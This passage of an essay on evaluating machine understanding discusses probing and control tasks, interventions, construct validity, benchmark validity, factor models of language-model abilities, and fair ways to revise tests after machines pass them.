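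In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. You give every word in the vocabulary a label by tossing a coin, then train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised which word has which label. Suppose a probe identifies the part of speech of 97% of words. That score is weak evidence about the network if the probe also gets 95% of the random labels right, and much better evidence if it gets only 60% right. Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained network, as Vafa and colleagues did in the taxi study, where their probe identified the intersection only 10% of the time.

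The other precaution is to use a weak probe, but a weak probe can miss information. The first linear probes for Othello missed the state of the board because they looked for black and white pieces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to know in advance what to look for. A network that represented its subject in an unfamiliar way could therefore fail every probe that people thought of.

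Control tasks also can't show that the network uses the information a probe extracts. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate simulation, from which an expert could extract the jet streams although no part of the program represents them. Nobody would say that the simulation understands jet streams. Interventions test this use directly, so they can also identify structures that have no effect on behaviour, like the encoded law of gravitation in the person who keeps misapplying it.

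Interventions also have weaknesses. Setting a feature to ten times its maximum shows that it can affect the output, but not what it does at ordinary strength. Networks also seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, so changing one may disturb others. Each intervention tests only one case, so changing discs on a sample of boards doesn't show what the model does on the rest, and the Othello model apparently did something different near the end of a game.

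For these reasons, evidence from inside a system is usually still a sample, and researchers have to generalise from it. The network trained on modular addition comes closest to an exception, because it was tiny and had one task with 12,769 possible questions. Nobody has as complete an account of how a leading language model does anything as varied as holding a conversation.

### Whether people have one coherent model

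Critics object that the taxi and orbit models lack a single consistent picture of their subject. Chen and colleagues point out that we can ask the same questions about how coherent and integrated a model must be when we consider people. Someone who knows that Reno is in Nevada, and that Nevada is east of California, may conclude that Reno is east of Los Angeles, when it is actually further west. A map drawn from everything that person believes about American cities would probably contain some impossible roads, but we would still say that they understand a good deal of geography. Kepler would have failed the test for Newtonian mechanics, yet he understood planetary orbits better than almost anyone else of his time.

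Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely on shortcuts and on competing mental processes. But they argue that people, unlike machines, can override a shortcut and look for a few principles that explain many facts. This describes scientists at their best, but it is a demanding standard for everyone else. The physics students who kept their common-sense beliefs about force did not meet it, but few people would conclude that they understood nothing about motion.

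A fairer standard would require a system's picture to be consistent enough for the cases it is supposed to handle. By that standard, the taxi model trained on shortest routes has a serious fault, because drivers often meet closed streets. But the test was also harder than real driving, because the model had only a list of past turns to go on. Few New Yorkers could give good directions after several random turns if they couldn't see the streets.

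## From a score to a claim: construct validity

Researchers who have a result from a test, probe or intervention still have to argue from it to a claim about understanding. Psychologists have long had to argue this way about people. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. A multiple-choice spelling test is fairly easy to check, because you can compare it with dictation. An anxiety test is harder to check, because no other measure of anxiety is clearly better.

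Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They used the word "construct" for a property, such as anxiety, that psychologists cannot observe directly and must infer from measurements. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct. The idea gave psychologists an alternative to strict operational definitions like Bridgman's, under which a test always measures the property because the test defines it.

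Some psychologists of the time preferred to keep the operational approach and just list the observations that each test predicts. Cronbach and Meehl objected that counsellors often have to predict behaviour in situations where nobody has tried the test. Suppose you know only that a test predicts how much students' palms sweat when they fail an exam. That won't help you advise someone about to start a stressful job, unless the test measures something more general, such as a tendency to become anxious.

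To find out whether a test measures anxiety, you need a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and, at some points, with things people can observe. They called these laws a nomological network. The network predicts what the test scores should and should not correlate with, and when such predictions come true, they justify interpreting the scores as a measure of the construct.

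In their example, a test correlates 0.50 with sweating after a failed exam, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate failing. Further studies find that it correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. It barely correlates with social class or career aims, although a test of ambition should correlate with both. Anxiety therefore explains the results much better than ambition does.

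A test can become more trustworthy than the judgment people first checked it against. People originally judged heat by touch, and the first thermometers were credible because their readings roughly matched what people felt. But those readings were also steadier than touch and fitted simpler laws, so people now trust the thermometer when the two differ. Similarly, people's impressions of whether a chatbot understands them are a reasonable place to start, but a well-supported test could eventually take precedence over those impressions.

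Cronbach and Meehl also wanted psychologists to estimate how valid a test is, instead of just declaring it valid. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition doesn't involve such knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 0.60² = 36%. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%.

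### Checking a test of comprehension

Researchers now distinguish several kinds of evidence that a test measures what its name suggests. Four of them are especially useful for comprehension.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example for a reading-comprehension test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The questions are a fair sample of everything the claim covers | The test includes stories, instructions and arguments, and asks where, when and why things happen |
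| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same ability | Systems that answer questions about a passage well also summarise it well |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with measures of other abilities | Scores do not mainly reflect general knowledge or skill at following formatting instructions |
| Predictive | Scores predict later performance | High scorers make fewer mistakes when they answer customers' questions about insurance policies |

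The Winograd schemas had weak content validity as a test of common sense because, as the researcher Yanai Elazar told Ananya, they only test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. Ananya also describes a failure of convergence. Six older language models had done well on benchmarks of inference between sentences, but they changed up to 58% of their decisions when researchers reworded sentences from outside the training data without changing their meaning. Two wordings of one question are about as similar as two measures can be, so the original scores were weak evidence that the models understood the sentences.

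### Whether the property has to cause the score

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, research on validity should focus on how the property produces the scores rather than on its network of correlations with other properties.

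In a primary school, height will correlate with reading scores, teachers' ratings and the number of books a child has read, because taller children tend to be older and so read better. A measure of reading should have all of those correlations, but height doesn't measure reading, because learning to read doesn't make anyone taller. Cronbach and Meehl could have discovered this by comparing children of the same age, and they did warn against intelligence questions that correlate too closely with age. Requiring that reading ability cause the scores explains more directly why height is not a test of reading.

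By the same requirement, Clever Hans's taps were a good measure of what his questioner expected. Pfungst showed this by changing what the questioner knew and watching Hans's answers change.

How well this view suits understanding depends on what understanding is. On a model-based account, an internal representation can cause a system's answers, and interventions like those on the Othello model can show that it does. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in doing well across a range of cases. The answers on a test are part of that range, so it would be odd to call the ability their cause. Dr Benchmark should therefore worry mainly about content validity, which is whether the test samples the range fairly, while Dr Decode needs evidence that an internal representation causes the answers.

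Borsboom and colleagues seem right that a claim to measure something implies that the thing exists. "Understanding" may not meet this requirement, because the word may cover several abilities and internal structures that usually occur together in people but not in machines. If so, a test of understanding has no single property to measure, though a good test could still measure one of the components. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) argues that "construct validity" has become a catch-all for several different problems. It helps to consider these problems separately.

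### From a contract-law exam to contract law

Suppose a language model scores 90% on a 100-question contract-law exam, and someone concludes that it understands contract law. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. The model scored 90% on this exam. | A correct answer key, and a record of the tools and number of attempts allowed |
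| 2. It would score about 90% on other exams of this kind. | A margin of error, and new questions that were not in its training data |
| 3. It reaches its answers from the facts and the law. | Answers that change when the relevant facts change, and a much lower score when the facts are missing |
| 4. It can deal with contract law in general. | A fair sample of the whole subject, including drafting, giving advice and noticing missing information |
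| 5. Being able to do this amounts to understanding contract law. | An account of understanding, and whatever further evidence that account requires |

Part of the second claim is a matter of arithmetic. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger supply, the standard error of the score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points. A range of about two standard errors either way runs from 84% to 96%. This allows for luck in which questions came up, but it doesn't allow for questions that leaked.

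To test the third claim, an examiner can change one legally relevant fact. Suppose Priya offers to sell Tom a car for £5,000. Tom offers £4,500, Priya refuses, and Tom then says he will pay £5,000. Under English law, they have no contract, because Tom's counter-offer ended Priya's offer. If Tom had only asked whether he could pay in instalments, her offer would normally have stayed open, and his acceptance would have made a contract. A model that gives the same answer in both cases is probably ignoring the difference between a counter-offer and an inquiry.

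An exam written for people can mislead most on the fourth claim. Examiners rarely check whether a law student can remember, forty pages into a contract, which party is the seller, because they know from experience that nearly all students can. They have no such experience with a new model, which might pass the exam and still lose track of the parties in a long document. Only a test with long documents would reveal this.

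The fifth claim is partly philosophical. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding can accept it almost as soon as the fourth is established. Someone with a model-based account also needs evidence about the system's internal workings. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience won't accept the claim on the basis of any exam.

Small doubts add up along the chain. If the first claim is certain and each of the other four is 90% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 66% likely (0.9⁴). The same score may also support the fourth claim well and the fifth badly. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." But many people don't need the conclusion. A law firm that wants contracts checked can stop at the fourth claim.

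### What benchmark papers provide

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark developers support claims like these. For the study, 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
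| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared the results with people's | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely agreed definition. Any definition of understanding would be contested, so using a contested one isn't necessarily a fault. But the paper should state which meaning it has chosen, because readers may otherwise take the score as evidence for another.

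The 53.4% is generous because the reviewers' examples of evidence included mere suggestions that a paper's design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% is more worrying because statistical tests are easy to run, and without them a reader can't tell whether even the second claim in the chain holds. The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers are also a few years old, so practice may have improved.

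Bean and colleagues illustrate the importance of fair sampling with AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. The exam therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model could do the same problems with awkward numbers. They also judge GSM8K, a benchmark of school problems, generally valid for school mathematics, but want more clarity where people extend its results to "logical reasoning". That extension corresponds to the fourth claim in the contract-law chain, where the inference first becomes doubtful.

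### Finding abilities behind many scores

Convergent and discriminant validity concern how scores on different tests go together, so researchers can study them by comparing many systems on many benchmarks at once. Kearns starts from the latent factor model, which psychologists use for people:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one system's scores, f is a shorter list of its abilities (called factors), L is a table of numbers for how strongly each ability affects each score, and e is whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as confusing instructions. With two abilities, reading (r) and arithmetic (a), and three benchmarks, the model might be:

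passage questions = 0.8r + 0.1a + e₁  
summaries = 0.7r + e₂  
sums = 0.1r + 0.9a + e₃

Passage questions and summaries both depend heavily on r, so they converge. Sums hardly depend on r, so the reading benchmarks also discriminate. Researchers don't know r, a or the table in advance, so they use a computer to estimate the values that best explain which scores rise and fall together. The result is only numbers, so calling one of the factors "reading" is the researcher's interpretation.

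Unlike people, language models can be made larger by adding parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. When a sample includes both small and large models, all the scores will therefore rise together, and factor analysis may find one big factor that reflects size, just as height reflects age among schoolchildren. Kearns mentions an earlier study of 29 models in which a factor labelled "comprehension" had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

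Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available language models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and larger language models scored higher on that factor. Kearns concludes that the "general ability" another study found in language models is best explained as a proxy for size.

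That conclusion seems too strong. Size accounted for only 47% of the variation in the big factor. Size and ability could also both explain the scores, since larger models may score higher because they have more of some general ability, just as older children read better than younger ones.

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, treats size as one influence on abilities and lets scores follow an S-shaped curve. The curve makes sense because multiple-choice scores start near the level of guessing and can't rise above 100%. Three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominated. But a version with the curve and no information about size gave almost the same figures (41%, 37% and 14%). The curve was therefore enough to split the large factor, which weakens the case that the factor was only size.

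To test whether the estimated abilities carry over to new tasks, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower 80% of scores on the omitted task to estimate how those abilities related to it, and tried to predict the top 20%.

| What the prediction used | Average squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model size alone | 3.56 |
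| An earlier method that makes no allowance for errors peculiar to one benchmark | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |

Kearns's model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 tasks. A coin tossed 19 times gives at least 12 heads about 18% of the time, and Kearns reports that the improvement was not statistically significant. About 70% of the improvement came from a single task. Both methods' advantage over size alone is more convincing, and it remains without that task. Scores on some tasks evidently help predict ability on others, beyond what size predicts. This is some evidence that language models have abilities broader than any one benchmark, though it doesn't show whether any of those abilities is understanding.

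### Six principles from research on infants and animals

A factor model needs scores from many systems. An examiner who wants to know about one system has to experiment on it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recommends learning from researchers who study babies and animals. These researchers can't ask their subjects to explain themselves, or assume that the subjects think like human adults. Mitchell draws six principles from their work. The principles also appeared in a 2026 *AI Magazine* article under Mitchell's name.

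1. **Watch for your own tendency to see human traits.** An expression that looks like a happy smile on a monkey is a sign of terror.
2. **Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments.** Pfungst did this with Clever Hans.
3. **Vary the questions.** If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to? Mitchell and Martha Lewis asked such questions with the alphabet in a new order. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models of the time did much worse.
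4. **Be curious about how the subject does it.** Many young children can count aloud before they know that the numbers stand for quantities.
5. **Distinguish competence from performance.** A subject may have an ability but fail the test for some unrelated reason.
6. **Study the mistakes, and publish negative results.** GPT-4 made more errors when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent, which gave a clue to how its training had shaped it.

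Applying the second principle takes patience. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape with googly eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Almost all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, but never when it was pushed down. When they varied the bouncing, babies preferred whichever puppet was paired with it, and had no preference when both were. The first group replied in 2015 that changes to the puppet show might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

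The fifth principle works in the subject's favour. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months don't look for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they don't know hidden objects still exist. Later researchers suggested that the babies know the toy is there, but forget to look for it or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

People who test AI systems need to apply both principles with equal effort. Anyone who looks for tricks behind every success but accepts every failure at face value will keep underestimating machines, and an enthusiast who does the reverse will keep overestimating them. Mitchell says that researchers who offer deflating explanations are often called "AI deniers". Their opponents complain that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it.

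### The charge of moving the goalposts

The complaint has some basis. People once regarded chess as a sign of intelligence, and then conversation and pronouns, and each test lost much of its standing once machines did well on it. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that current models already meet any reasonable standard for general intelligence, including Turing's. Their case is roughly this:

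1. We judge whether other people are intelligent by what they can do, across a reasonable range of subjects and at a reasonable depth.
2. We don't require them to be free of errors, to master every subject, or to show us how their brains work.
3. Current language models do as well as people across a wide range of subjects.
4. So we should either call the models intelligent or explain why they have to meet a stricter standard.

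The second step is persuasive, since a physicist who can't speak Mandarin is still intelligent. The third step is stronger now than when the comment appeared, given results such as the 49 correct physics calculations out of 50. But the argument is about intelligence, and someone who thinks that understanding requires a body or conscious experience could accept all of it and still deny that the models understand.

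Critics can also defend the stricter standard by pointing to what The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes as a profoundly uneven set of abilities. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly keep track of who is selling what to whom, so the exam is evidence of many abilities it doesn't test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell argues that AI systems work by non-human mechanisms and that we lack adequate ways to measure them. If so, the same score may support a smaller claim about a model than about a person. This is a reason to test models on more things, but not to ignore what they can do.

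*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge, describes a *Science* article which argues that the old focus on human-like intelligence still influences discussion of AI, and which suggests evaluating progress without comparing systems with people. That would suit an engineer who wants to know what a system is good for, but it wouldn't settle whether the system understands, since people are the clearest examples of understanding we have.

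Sometimes it is right to change a test after a machine passes it. If a score is only evidence of understanding, a pass can reveal a fault in the test, as Hans's success eventually revealed a fault in the way people questioned him. According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers whose results contradict their expectations can conclude that the test doesn't measure the construct, that their theory is wrong, or that the experiment was faulty.

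"The Winograd Schema Challenge" predicted that no system without common sense would do well on its schemas. When language models did well, researchers could blame the test or conclude that the models had some common sense. But a sceptic who blames the test every time makes the claim that machines don't understand impossible to refute. Three checks can help separate a fair revision of the test from an excuse for dismissing the result.

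A defect in a test of understanding has to be one that you can state without mentioning who passed, so "a computer can do it" doesn't count. The Winograd question about the tree that crashed through a roof contained a telltale word association, which anyone could have found by counting phrases before any machine had tried the question. This is still a defect even though researchers looked harder for defects once machines began to succeed. Similarly, if the interrogators in a Turing test mostly made small talk, that is a fault in the test whoever won.

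**The revision must make new predictions that could turn out wrong.** Cronbach and Meehl say that anyone who changes a test or a theory must collect fresh data before relying on the change. A critic who thinks a model uses word association to decide what a pronoun refers to should predict that it will still do well when the sentences are nonsense, and much worse on new questions without the associations. RoBERTa's score on nonsensical sentences partly confirmed the first prediction, but also showed that association didn't explain all of its score on the real ones. Stating the objection before any machine has passed is even better, as "The Winograd Schema Challenge" did when it warned against questions that word associations could answer.

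**The same standard must apply to people.** The simplest way to check is to give them the revised test, because a test that most people fail can't be a minimum requirement for understanding. Only about a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. It would also be unfair to dismiss a benchmark for lacking evidence of validity that we don't require of a personality test. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are. Applying the same standard can still require different tests. Teachers know a great deal about how pupils go wrong, so an examiner may need to ask a model more questions than a pupil to be equally sure that it understands.

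WinoGrande, the larger replacement for the Winograd schemas, does well on these checks. It identifies a defect, filters it out and tests people on the same questions. However, the filter also splits up many of the sentence pairs that had made the original test hard to pass using shortcuts.

If models keep passing fairly revised tests, a sceptic should gradually change their mind. Whoever revises a test predicts that systems without the ability will fail the new version. With each pass, it becomes less likely that the models lack the ability and that every test happened to be faulty. A sceptic who rejects the latest test should therefore be able to say what result on the next one would persuade them.
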